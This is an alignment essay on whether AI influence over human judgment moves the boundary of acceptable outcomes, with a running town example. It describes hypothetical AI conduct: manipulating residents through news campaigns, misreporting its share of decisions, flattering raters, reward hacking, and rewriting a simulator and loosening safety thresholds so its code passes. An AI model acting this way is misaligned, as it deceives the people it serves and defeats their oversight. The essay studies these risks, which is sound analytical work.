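# Whether the boundary of acceptable outcomes stays fixed when AI shapes human judgment

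## What is the boundary of acceptable outcomes, and who draws it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of this work treats people's preferences as fixed and tries to find them out and then satisfy them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that AI systems also help shape what people notice, value and endorse, so preferences can change while a system is trying to satisfy them.

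The target may also be less exact than people usually assume. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay at home with a mother who badly needed him or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. Going is definitely better if the crossing is easy, and staying is definitely better if it is nearly hopeless, but in between there is plausibly a range of cases where neither is definitely better. Some people think much of human value is like this, so that no single future is the right one. They find this reassuring because an advanced AI would have many acceptable outcomes to aim at, which would make the target easier to hit.

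Having many acceptable outcomes is reassuring only if the AI's influence does not change which outcomes are acceptable. If an outcome is acceptable because people endorse it, an AI that influences people can change which outcomes qualify. An outcome that everyone would refuse today could then become acceptable, even if the AI had become no better at pursuing acceptable outcomes.

### Outcomes, judges and the region A(θ)

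An outcome is a state of the world that an AI's actions might bring about. A judge is a person or group whose endorsement settles whether an outcome is acceptable, or is at least evidence that it is. The acceptable region is the set of outcomes that a given judge endorses or would tolerate, so it can include outcomes the judge would never have chosen. The boundary, or edge, separates these outcomes from those the judge rejects. An optimizer is a system that searches for the outcome that scores highest on some objective.

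What a judge accepts depends on the judge's state of mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write θ (the Greek letter theta) for that state and include in it anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome. Add a pass mark c, and the numbers become a region:

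A(θ) = all outcomes o for which R_θ(o) ≥ c

The choice of c matters little. θ matters more, because it lets us replace a vague worry with the definite question of whether the AI can change θ, and with it A(θ). In a toy case from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he comes to believe them. If he became a believer, he would want to see them always, even if he later stopped believing. No way of treating Bob is best by both standards, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which standard to use.

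A change in θ can be shallow or deep. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and they cite evidence that all of these change over a life. They also point out that asking people what they prefer can alter the answer. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate, though the two numbers convey the same information. A survey meant only to locate the boundary may therefore nudge it.

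In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) gives the general form of the view that judges' responses determine what is acceptable. On a response-dependent account, an action is wrong if any being of a certain sort, considering it under certain conditions, would disapprove. Someone has to specify which beings and which conditions, and whether the standard is rigid (always the responses of one fixed set of judges) or non-rigid (whatever responses people have at the time).

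### A town and its five residents

For example, a town could hand a share x of its public decisions, from 0 to 100 percent, to an AI. Each of its five residents has a limit on the share they accept, and these limits are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent.

| Share of decisions handed to the AI | Residents who accept it |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 5 |
| above 20, up to 30 | 4 |
| above 30, up to 40 | 3 |
| above 40, up to 50 | 2 |
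| above 50, up to 60 | 1 |
| above 60 | 0 |

The boundary is at 20 if everyone has to agree, 40 if a majority is enough, and 60 if a single willing resident is enough. Each resident's judgment is the same in all three cases, so the boundary depends on the rule for combining judgments as much as on the judgments themselves. Whoever picks the rule can move the boundary by up to 40 points.

When AI changes people's minds, how far a boundary moves depends on whose mind changes as well as on how much. If the AI persuades the resident with the limit of 40 to accept anything up to 55, the majority line moves only to 50, because the resident with the limit of 50 is now in the middle. The unanimous line stays at 20. To move it, the AI would have to persuade the most cautious resident, and raising that resident's limit from 20 to 35 would move the line only to 30, the next-lowest limit.

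Both of these changes widen the region, because the judges accept outcomes they used to reject and still accept the old ones. A change can also shift the region. A resident who comes to think human officials are hopelessly slow might accept shares between 30 and 70 but reject anything lower, including a share of 10, which everyone used to accept.

The example simplifies a lot. Outcomes lie along one line, every limit is sharp, and everyone starts out content with no AI at all.

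### Three zones

The town's outcomes fall into three zones. All the judges accept shares up to 20, none accepts a share above 60, and some accept and others reject the borderline outcomes between 20 and 60. Vallentyne describes the same three zones for morality in general. For example, a certain form of affirmative action may be neither permissible nor impermissible if some of the relevant judges approve of it and others disapprove. Vallentyne thinks a response-dependent account remains plausible if this middle category is limited, but not if the judges disagree too much. The town's middle zone is twice as wide as the zone everyone accepts, so it is not obviously limited.

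Borderline cases can arise within a single mind as well as from disagreement. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, borrows a case from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31. On one theory that Gamester describes, the way people use a word like "wrong" leaves open which of many precise boundaries it has, and a borderline case falls inside some of those boundaries but not all. Broome works with a version of this idea, in which a vague property is a package of sharp properties, its "sharpenings", and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every one. The town fits this version if each resident's limit counts as one sharpening of "acceptable share". A share of 15 is then definitely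 acceptable, a share of 70 definitely isn't, and a share of 45 is neither.

Other philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that there is a sharp line even in Darryl's case, at some exact number of microseconds, and that nobody can know where it is. In Timothy Williamson's leading version of the theory, the line depends on how people use the word, so small changes in usage can move it even though nobody can know where it is. Gamester reports a common intuition that counts against applying this to morality. When two communities call very different things wrong, they seem to be disagreeing, not merely using one word for two things.

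Adding a middle zone still leaves the difficulty of drawing lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. Many philosophers conclude that "borderline" has borderline cases, though some think this is an illusion. An engineer who told an AI to stay out of the borderline zone would therefore have to decide where that zone begins, and its edge might be just as blurred.

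Psychologists have measured something like the three zones in individual people. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues call them latitudes of acceptance, rejection and noncommitment. In one of their studies, Indian students in the United States sorted 50 statements about India, from very favorable to very unfavorable. Ten were publicly committed nationalists, and ten took no part in Indian affairs, though they too thought well of their country. The nationalists rejected 30.3 statements on average and left 3.7 undecided, while the less involved students rejected 14.9 and left 13.2 undecided. The samples are tiny, and sorting statements differs from judging outcomes. Still, if the width of the undecided zone depends on how much a person cares, an AI might widen that zone without arguing for anything, by making people care less. The study does not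 test this, because it compares different people rather than changing anyone's involvement.

### Goodhart's law

An optimizer usually works on a measure of what people want, such as ratings or clicks, and such measures become unreliable when optimized hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who cannot observe a goal G and so permits every state that scores above some threshold on a proxy M. If M is G plus noise, choosing very high values of M also means choosing a lot of noise. Very high values may also come from unusual conditions in which the old link between M and G no longer holds. The regulator's own intervention can also break the link, as can other people gaming the measure. *Reward Hacking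 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the law to AI training, where the proxy comes from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. Early on, a high score goes with real quality. Under strong optimization, the model moves toward outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features dominate the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes a strong case, in which pushing the proxy ever higher drives the goal to its minimum, from cases in which the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.

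In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced a failure by training a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarding it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate score, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7.2 percent, mostly because the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90 to 11 percent. Longer texts earned more reward, so the model wrote until it reached the length limit and was cut off before the answer, which belonged at the end. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

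The failure on the legal questions was easy to see because they had right answers that nothing the model wrote could change. An AI can change people's approval, though, much as windmills change the wind in an example from Manheim and Garrabrant. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that the wind changes and the model is no longer accurate. If approval is only evidence of what is acceptable, this is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, and somebody might notice the gap between measure and goal. But if approval is what makes an outcome acceptable, an AI that raises approval of an outcome also makes it more acceptable, so no gap opens.

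### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose the town decides by majority, so the line is at 40, and the AI's objective rewards it for handling more decisions.

The AI may simply propose 40, an outcome near the edge. Nobody has changed their mind or believes anything false, and a majority accepts the result. One can still dislike it, because it leaves no margin for misjudging where the edge is.

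Suppose instead that the AI takes over 55 percent of the decisions and reports 35. It has deceived the residents about the outcome they are judging, and they approve of 35 percent but would still refuse 55. Because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ, a lie changes θ just as persuasion does, so a change in θ alone doesn't show which one occurred. A rough test is to tell the residents the truth. If they go back to refusing 55 percent, their standards never changed. The test is rough because a lie can also have a lasting effect on standards. For example, a resident might accept a higher share after hearing an invented story about corrupt officials, and go on accepting it after learning the story was false.

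The AI could also try to change what the residents value. It might choose the news they see and praise those who delegate, until the residents whose limits were 30 and 40 both accept anything up to 55. The AI could then honestly report that a majority accepts 55.

Finally, the limits may rise as a side effect. The AI runs the buses well, residents get used to it, and the officials who knew the work retire. Some years later a majority accepts 55, although the AI's plan did not depend on changing anyone's mind.

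Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences people if their states of mind develop differently from how they would have developed had the AI done nothing. This definition covers both the news campaign and the buses. They say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences people. This second definition comes closer to capturing purpose, but it can still include side effects. If every best way of running the buses makes residents more trusting, the objective creates an influence incentive even if their trust adds nothing to the AI's score. To call the change purposeful, we would also want evidence that the change itself raised the score and that the AI would have acted differently if the change had not raised it.

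Real systems can combine deception about an output with influence on the person judging it. Many developers train language models on human comparisons of their outputs, and Carroll and colleagues warn that this may lead a model to win over the people comparing them by flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Hiding information is deception, while flattery may instead influence the judge. Training rewards the resulting approval in both cases.

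The later sections mostly discuss changes in what people value, whether an AI causes them deliberately or as a side effect. They also discuss choosing near the edge, as a comparison, and deception, in cases where the evidence fits either deception or a change of standards.

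## Is an outcome acceptable because people endorse it, and which people?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same question about what the people in the town accept. Suppose the AI's news campaign has worked, and a majority now accepts letting the AI make 55 percent of the decisions. Either the campaign has made 55 percent acceptable, or the majority is now mistaken about what is acceptable.

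Philosophers on both sides of this question can agree that people, at least under good conditions, endorse exactly the outcomes that are acceptable. Koons (2003) points out in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* that they disagree about whether people endorse these outcomes because they are acceptable, or the outcomes are acceptable because people endorse them. A thermometer reads 30 degrees because the room is that warm, and holding a match to the thermometer doesn't warm the room. But a candidate becomes mayor because people voted that way, so changing enough votes changes who becomes mayor. If endorsement is like the thermometer reading, it only indicates which outcomes are acceptable, whereas if it is like the vote, it makes them acceptable.

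### The schema and its blanks

People who think endorsement is like the vote hold a response-dependent account, which Vallentyne writes as a schema, roughly like this:

x is P =df for any being of sort B, if x were presented to it under conditions C, it would respond in manner R

Response-dependent accounts define a moral term by the response of some being or group. For "acceptable", the response is endorsing an outcome or at least tolerating it. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) includes among these accounts divine command theories, in which the relevant being is God, as well as theories about ideal observers and about ordinary human dispositions.

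Unless the schema limits which beings can be B, every property counts as response-dependent. Vallentyne imagines perfect square-detectors, hypothetical beings that perceive all and only square things as square. If B could include them, being square would be response-dependent, and similar detectors can be imagined for any other property. One remedy is to allow only beings that actually exist.

Vallentyne also requires that the beings respond to features of the thing itself, rather than responding at random or to their surroundings. This excludes some crude ways of altering judges. If a drug in the water made the residents approve of whatever was in front of them, their approval wouldn't count, because it would have nothing to do with the AI's share of decisions. But the requirement does not exclude the news campaign, because the residents still respond to the share afterwards, even though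 the limit they accept has changed.

### Moral realism

Moral realists think endorsement can be evidence that an outcome is acceptable, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, but that acceptability does not depend on anyone's attitude. Much of ordinary moral argument seems to assume the same. Koons takes from the philosopher Michael Smith the platitude that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. And people who turn against a practice such as slavery usually think it was wrong even when they accepted it.

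Realists can also say that explaining why we approve of something doesn't show that we are right to approve of it. Koons quotes Christine Korsgaard on a theory that traces morality to powerful evolved instincts. The theory might explain why people behave well, but people who learned that nothing else supported their instincts might want to be rid of them. A resident who learned that her enthusiasm for the AI came from a news campaign could want to be rid of that enthusiasm too.

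So if realists are right, altering the judges makes them wrong without changing what is acceptable. But what harms people depends on what they are like. Koons notes that teasing a thick-skinned friend can be harmless when the same teasing would be cruel to someone sensitive, though the rule against cruelty is the same for both. If the AI made the residents stop caring about running their own town, taking decisions away from them might hurt them less. A realist could then consistently say that a larger share had become acceptable under the same standard. The outcome would have changed, because it would include different people, but an optimizer might still benefit from that change.

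The usual objections to realism are about what these moral facts could be and how anyone could know them. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes realism as positing a normative "territory" that our moral "map" aims to match, and reports the worry that nobody can explain why the map should be accurate, even after long reflection. This worry matters more when AI is changing people's moral judgment. Under realism, the boundary of acceptable outcomes stays fixed, but people can find it only by using their judgment, and they may be just as confident in that judgment after it has been changed as they were before.

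### Whatever people accept at the time

On the simplest response-dependent account, an act is wrong if the members of the agent's own society, as they are at the time, would disapprove of it. This standard is non-rigid, meaning that it changes as the society's attitudes change. It requires no mysterious moral facts, and it doesn't bind people to the judgments of earlier generations. A community that comes to accept cremation, or lending at interest, need not conclude that its ancestors were mistaken. Any institution that polls people and goes by the result applies roughly this standard.

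Here, altering the judges does move the boundary. The town's majority line moves from 40 to 55, and nobody is mistaken before or after.

Vallentyne objects that people's responses could become depraved. A mutation, or something in the atmosphere that affected character, might lead a whole society to approve of torture for fun. Under the account, torture for fun would then be permissible there, which Vallentyne finds crazy. The example is useful because the cause is so arbitrary. Nobody has argued for torture or learned anything new about it, yet under the account the new approval counts exactly as much as the old disapproval did.

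The account may work better for judging whether people acted well given what they believed and valued. Vallentyne thinks a non-rigid standard is not clearly wrong for that purpose. But the town wants to know whether the outcome is acceptable, and the residents' sincerity doesn't show that it is.

We can also ask what the residents would accept if they were somewhat better informed, more rational and kinder, which makes approval of torture less likely. But as long as the answer still depends partly on people's actual dispositions, whoever changes those dispositions can change the answer.

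### The responses of one fixed group

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He says this raises, among other questions, who "we" are. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", according to *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021).

In a passage that Koons quotes, Lewis imagines that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above all else. It seems wrong to say that seasickness and sleaze would then have been values. Lewis avoids this conclusion by rigidifying the definition, which means reading it as always referring to the dispositions we actually have. We then judge the imagined world by our actual dispositions, so they are not values there either.

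But Lewis wrote that rigidifying seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away". The worry remains because the sleaze-lovers can rigidify too. When they talk about the dispositions they "actually" have, they mean the ones they have in their own world, so by their definition sleaze is a value in every world, including ours. Nothing in the method favors our definition over theirs, except that ours is the one we use.

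The definition may also not match what people mean by "value". *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir, 2020) quotes Lewis as saying that people who investigate values ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, because there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir's counterexample is someone who cares about having extremely clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. This state of mind is familiar, which suggests that people don't ignore the possibility. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept, though one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept. A town that adopted a rigid standard would be making a proposal of this kind.

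Vallentyne is more positive about what rigid standards achieve, but argues that they are really a form of objectivism. Suppose the majority of residents stop at 40 percent because, beyond that, nobody in town could check the AI's decisions before they took effect, and the town fixes the standard to those residents as they were on the day the AI started. In every possible case, a share is then acceptable exactly when people can still check the decisions, whatever later residents think. Vallentyne counts properties that always go together in this way as one property, so being acceptable just is leaving the decisions open to checking. The residents' responses only helped to identify that property.

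Vallentyne compares this with water. We can identify water as the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and H₂O would still be water if nobody drank it and something else flowed in rivers.

The argument depends on what counts as a property. If the residents had several unrelated reasons for their limit, the property would be an either-or combination of them, and some philosophers deny that such a combination is a genuine property. Vallentyne replies that the argument needs only a broad sense of "property", in which anything that things can have in common counts. That seems enough here, because the town cares about whether later opinions can change which outcomes qualify, and under the rigid standard they can't.

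Under a rigid standard, as under moral realism, the altered judges are therefore wrong. A rigid standard also avoids the problem with torture for fun, because later people's approval is irrelevant. But this works only if the chosen group would disapprove of torture. If a slaveholding society had fixed its standard to the responses of its own majority, slavery would have counted as acceptable ever after. A rigid standard excludes later improvements as well as later corruption, so a lot depends on whose responses the town fixes and when.

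### Idealized judges

Instead of choosing among real, flawed groups, one could appeal to idealized judges. In a simple ideal observer theory, an act is wrong if fully rational and perfectly benevolent beings would disapprove of it under ideal conditions. Michael Smith, in Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, cites Roderick Firth's 1952 paper on the ideal observer and work by C. D. Broad as related to his own dispositional view. In full-information theories, a tradition going back to Henry Sidgwick, the standard is instead what a particular person would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

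Judging an outcome by what fully informed judges would approve is appealing because much real approval comes from ignorance, haste or spite, and people often withdraw it when they notice this. Under this standard, approval that the AI won by misreporting its share of the decisions would not count, since fully informed judges would know the actual share.

These theories differ in what they imply when people's judgment has been altered. Nobody in the town is an ideal observer, so a news campaign makes the residents wrong without changing the ideal observer's verdict. Vallentyne therefore classes the ideal observer theory as rigid. A full-information theory starts from an actual person, so changing that person may change the result. If the campaign has given a resident a real taste for being looked after, the resident might keep it even after learning all the facts.

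Vallentyne, following Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, notes that the more we idealize the judges, the less they resemble the people doing the assessing. Typical people are not perfectly rational or fully benevolent, and it's unclear why the reactions of judges who are should guide them.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why response-dependence theorists, who think people's responses make things acceptable, would want to improve the judges. If you want to know the time, you have a reason to keep fresh batteries in your watch, because the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever your watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and you would lose that reason. Realists can recommend better judges because better judges are more likely to find the right answer. Response-dependence theorists need another reason, because they rarely let all of our actual responses count, as *Idealizing Still Not Off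 the Hook* observes.

One reply appeals to color. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we mean people with normal eyesight in decent light, and we can say so without supposing that redness is independent of how things look. The reply has some force, because we have a settled practice of taking things to the window to see their color, and a fairly settled practice of discounting approval that people gave while drunk or misinformed. But we have no comparable practice for discounting approval from people who want the wrong things. The analogy therefore supports only a modest idealization, which corrects for impairment and misinformation but not for what people want. Under that idealization, someone can still move the boundary of acceptable outcomes by changing what people want.

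### No innocent dispositions

Even if there is a good reason to idealize, ideal judges settle the boundary only where they agree, and Koons doubts that they would. He attacks theories that make moral truth depend on a feeling or desire people would have under ideal conditions. One of his objections is that no single feeling is the right response. After Chinese soldiers had killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk spoke of sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Others might have felt anger or disgust, and none of these reactions seems mistaken. This objection largely doesn't apply to an account based on endorsement, because people can reject an outcome whatever they feel about it.

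Koons's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that moral commitments shape dispositions as much as dispositions shape commitments. Defenders of ideal conditions assume that people have much the same underlying dispositions, so that with enough knowledge and imagination they would reach the same verdict in most cases. But under ideal conditions, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while someone else with the same knowledge might not object to killing them painlessly for food. Koons calls the idea of dispositions untouched by upbringing and earlier commitments "the myth of the innocent disposition".

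Two obvious repairs fail, according to Koons. The first is to require ideal judges to start with the right moral commitments, but the theory was meant to establish which commitments are right. The second is to imagine judges with no prior commitments, but their responses would be far too crude to support a whole morality. If he is right, the town can't undo the news campaign by returning its residents to an uninfluenced state and using their judgments to locate the boundary, because they were never in such a state.

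There could still be a boundary. Vallentyne can put disputed cases such as eating animals in the middle zone, where the ideal judges disagree, and keep a firm line where they all agree, perhaps at torture for fun. We don't know how much would fall outside the middle zone, because ideal judges are hypothetical. Koons also says he is less worried by accounts that use judgments or beliefs instead of feelings, because a judgment is easier to criticize as irrational. Endorsement is arguably closer to a judgment, but upbringing shapes people's judgments too, so this only partly resolves the worry.

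The best reply is McDowell's *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), which defends a rigid account. McDowell compares values with colors, but says that something only has to cause a certain response to be red, whereas it has to merit a response to be valuable, meaning that there is good reason to respond that way. Koons exempts theories of this kind from his attack. If slavery merits outrage, it merited outrage even when most people were incapable of feeling it. McDowell adds that when such a theory mentions us "as we are", this includes whatever abilities we need to recognize value. People who had lost those abilities might no longer want what is valuable, but that would not be evidence about what is valuable. He also says that our idea of what is valuable is a work in progress.

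This answers the charge of relativism, but it relies heavily on the word "merit". To find out whether the campaign worsened the residents' judgment or improved it, we would need to know which response is merited when an AI makes 55 percent of the decisions, and we can't learn that by observing how the residents respond.

### Acceptable to whom?

Other philosophers accept that judges won't converge and give up on a single boundary. In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, Egan (2021) groups several views on which people are mostly right about a subject even though they hold very different opinions about it. The differing opinions can belong to two people or to one person at different times.

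Egan's own relativism starts from the dispositional theory. If a value has to draw the same response from everybody, there may be no values. If each of us has a private kind of value, people who seem to disagree are talking about different things. Egan proposes that judging something to be valuable is classifying oneself, roughly as someone disposed to value it. Two people can then make the same judgment and it can be true of one and false of the other, just as when both think "I am left-handed" and only one of them is.

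In the town, this means that a resident who refused 55 percent before the campaign was right to refuse it then and is right to accept it now. The residents who held out are also right to keep rejecting it, but they can't easily tell their neighbors that the campaign has led them into error. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, calls this the problem of disagreement. It is clearest if "wrong" takes its content from each speaker's own moral system, because people with different systems then don't contradict each other. Relativism of Egan's sort and expressivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes, both seemed to solve the problem, but Dreier argues that neither does.

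That is a serious problem here, because the people who most need to say that something has gone wrong are those who have watched their neighbors change. If relativism is true, they can say little more than that they themselves have not changed.

### Who applies a fixed standard?

Suppose the town prefers a rigid standard. Its charter defines an "acceptable" share as one that a majority of residents would have accepted on the day the AI started. Fifty-five percent is then unacceptable, even if a later campaign persuades most residents to accept it.

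The campaign might still change what people mean by the word. Vallentyne describes one rigid account in which moral words work like "I" and "now", so each speaker refers to the responses of their own society at the time of speaking. A resident who called 55 percent unacceptable before the campaign and one who calls it acceptable afterwards could then both be telling the truth, because they use the word for different properties. Vallentyne mentions a remedy without exploring it. The first use of the word would fix its meaning, as in Saul Kripke's theory of names, and later speakers would inherit that meaning through the history of its use. If the charter works like that, the altered residents who call 55 percent acceptable are saying something false.

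They would still say it, though, and vote accordingly. Defining the meter by a metal bar in Paris did not correct a tape measure that had stretched, but someone could at least compare the tape with the bar. The residents have only records of what people used to accept, and they would read those records with their present judgment. They might find the old limit of 40 too cautious and amend the charter.

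Thinking harder might not help the altered residents either. McDowell allows that if people became incapable of recognizing value, no amount of reflection would bring their motives back into line with it. For the old boundary to have any effect, someone or something else would have to apply it. Some designers want the AI itself to do this. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, is a proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

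## Why would an optimizer go to the edge, and when would it gain by moving the edge?

A charter can specify who applies the standard, but the AI still has to pick one of the outcomes the standard allows. Suppose the town lets the AI take any share of decisions, x, that a majority of residents accepts, which makes the limit 40 percent. The AI stays within that limit and looks for the share with the highest score.

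If the score is simply x, every extra percentage point adds the same amount, and the AI stops at 40 only because that is the limit. If the score is x − x²/60, extra decisions add less and less, perhaps because the AI handles the harder ones badly. This score rises to 15 at x = 30, then falls to about 13.3 at x = 40. The AI therefore stops at 30, well inside the region, and would do so even without a limit.

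Even a perfect optimizer ends up at the edge only if its score is still rising there. That is probably common, because people tend to set limits only where they expect somebody to want more.

Geometry gives another reason to expect outcomes near the edge. The town's outcomes lie along one line, but real outcomes differ in many respects. Suppose the acceptable ones fill a ball in n dimensions. Cutting the ball's radius by 5 percent multiplies its volume by 0.95ⁿ, which leaves 95 percent of the volume in one dimension but only 0.6 percent in 100 dimensions. An outcome picked uniformly at random from the 100-dimensional ball therefore has about a 99.4 percent chance of lying within 5 percent of the radius from the surface. Finding an AI's outcome near the edge is thus weak evidence that the AI was pushing against a limit.

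The optimizer's outcome still differs from the random one. If the score rises steadily in one direction, the optimizer goes to the farthest point in that direction, while a random point in the ball is typically only about a tenth of the radius from the center along that line. Real regions can have other shapes.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an AI whose score rises with every attribute that people care about but may trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. They consider the frontier of what is possible, where one attribute can rise only if another falls, and prove that for any point on it, including the one people like least, some score of this kind drives the AI there. In their example, a restaurant's AI is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet with some such scores it does best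 by serving as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction completely.

That frontier is the edge of what is possible. The edge of what people accept may lie well inside it, and the AI will stop there only if something makes it treat people's acceptance as a limit.

Another of their results supports the hope that many acceptable outcomes make the target easier to hit. Suppose the world has 100 possible states, and a score disagrees with people's values about some of them. If people regard no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state can be enough for optimization to produce the worst outcome. If they regard 20 states as perfect (and don't value all the others equally), the score must disagree about at least 21 states for this to happen. Cross and colleagues show only that such scores exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They also assume that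 people's values don't change.

### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that the highest-scoring solution to most goals we might give a powerful AI will be a weird extreme. Bill Hibbard once suggested using pictures of smiling faces to teach AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. It would make each face as small as possible to fit in more of them, because the goal didn't specify how big a face should be.

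Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Maximizing people's safety, for example, would reduce their freedom to nothing. The town has this problem too, because its limit restricts how many decisions the AI may take but not which ones. An AI rewarded for influence over the town could obey the limit exactly and take the 40 percent of decisions that matter most.

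Yudkowsky expects that adding the missing constraint will fail repeatedly, because the best remaining solution will probably be extreme as well. For example, if an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the building, its owner might forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI could then build other machines, not bound by that rule, to flood the building.

The prediction that an optimizer will go to the edge is about very capable systems, and it depends on what the score leaves out. The score x − x²/60, for example, is highest at x = 30, not at an extreme. But a system that searches more strategies than anyone can imagine also searches more ways to exploit an omission, so a weaker system's past good behavior is limited reassurance.

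### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

People would recognize the disasters in Yudkowsky's examples as soon as they saw them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a thought experiment to argue that letting people inspect the possible outcomes and choose their favorite could still end in disaster. In it, an evil AI is allowed only to design future worlds and show them to people, who decide which to bring about. The AI designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details too complicated for anyone to check.

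Armstrong then drops the assumption that an AI designs the siren world. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them, so an unrestricted search for the world that does best on inspection could find one. It could also find a "marketing world", in which no one has hidden anything on purpose, but which does well because everything in it serves to impress the inspector. A world that is good to live in is at a disadvantage in this search, because some of what it contains has to serve other purposes.

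Hidden suffering deceives inspectors about the outcome. But Armstrong also imagines a siren world that seems to teach its inspectors what goodness is and settles each of their doubts as it comes up. After enough of this, the inspectors may be judging by a different standard, in which case the inspection has moved the boundary it was supposed to check worlds against.

Armstrong recommends choosing at random among worlds that people would judge good enough, because siren and marketing worlds should be rare among them. The main objection is that this may do worse than choosing the top-scoring world. If inspection gives our best estimate of how good a world is, the top-scoring world will probably be worse than it looks, but not necessarily worse than a random world with a lower score. Lowering the threshold lets in some better worlds and some worse ones. The reply is that impressing the inspector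 leaves fewer resources for other things, much as a world with the most possible bananas probably has no apples.

I think neither side wins this in general, because it depends on what the highest-scoring outcomes are like.

### Searching less hard

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which an AI has three possible answers to a prompt. Before optimization, it gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. An AI that maximizes the reward always gives the third answer, the least acceptable of the three.

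A quantilizer searches less hard. Jessica Taylor's proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a human might do, weighted by how likely a human is to do them. The AI ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth, say, or the top half. Applied to the three answers, this gives the following results:

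| How the AI chooses | Chance of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.74 |
| At random from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| At random from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Highest reward | 100% | 0.40 |

Some optimization improves the result here, but too much makes it worse than no optimization would. If the third answer's true acceptability were 0.95, though, the maximizer would do best, as the objection to Armstrong suggests.

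In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing a score weakly enough can improve on uninformed behavior, even if the score carries very little information about what people want. For very capable systems, they expect the opposite. In their example, an AI that runs an energy grid must keep outages low, and its code must pass tests in a simulator. The AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes.

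A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of its base distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as great. For the top hundredth, the factor is 100. This guarantee is useful if the base distribution is very safe, but of little use if common actions in it do harm that the score ignores. *When to use quantilization* states the needed assumption for a teacher who writes the reward, who may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar condition. An agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward does well if states with false readings are a small fraction of the total.

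That assumption looks doubtful when the harm is a change in the people who judge outcomes, because flattery, campaigning and selective reporting are ordinary human behavior. A quantilizer that imitates town officials would be unlikely to drug the water supply, but it might well run a news campaign, since officials already do that.

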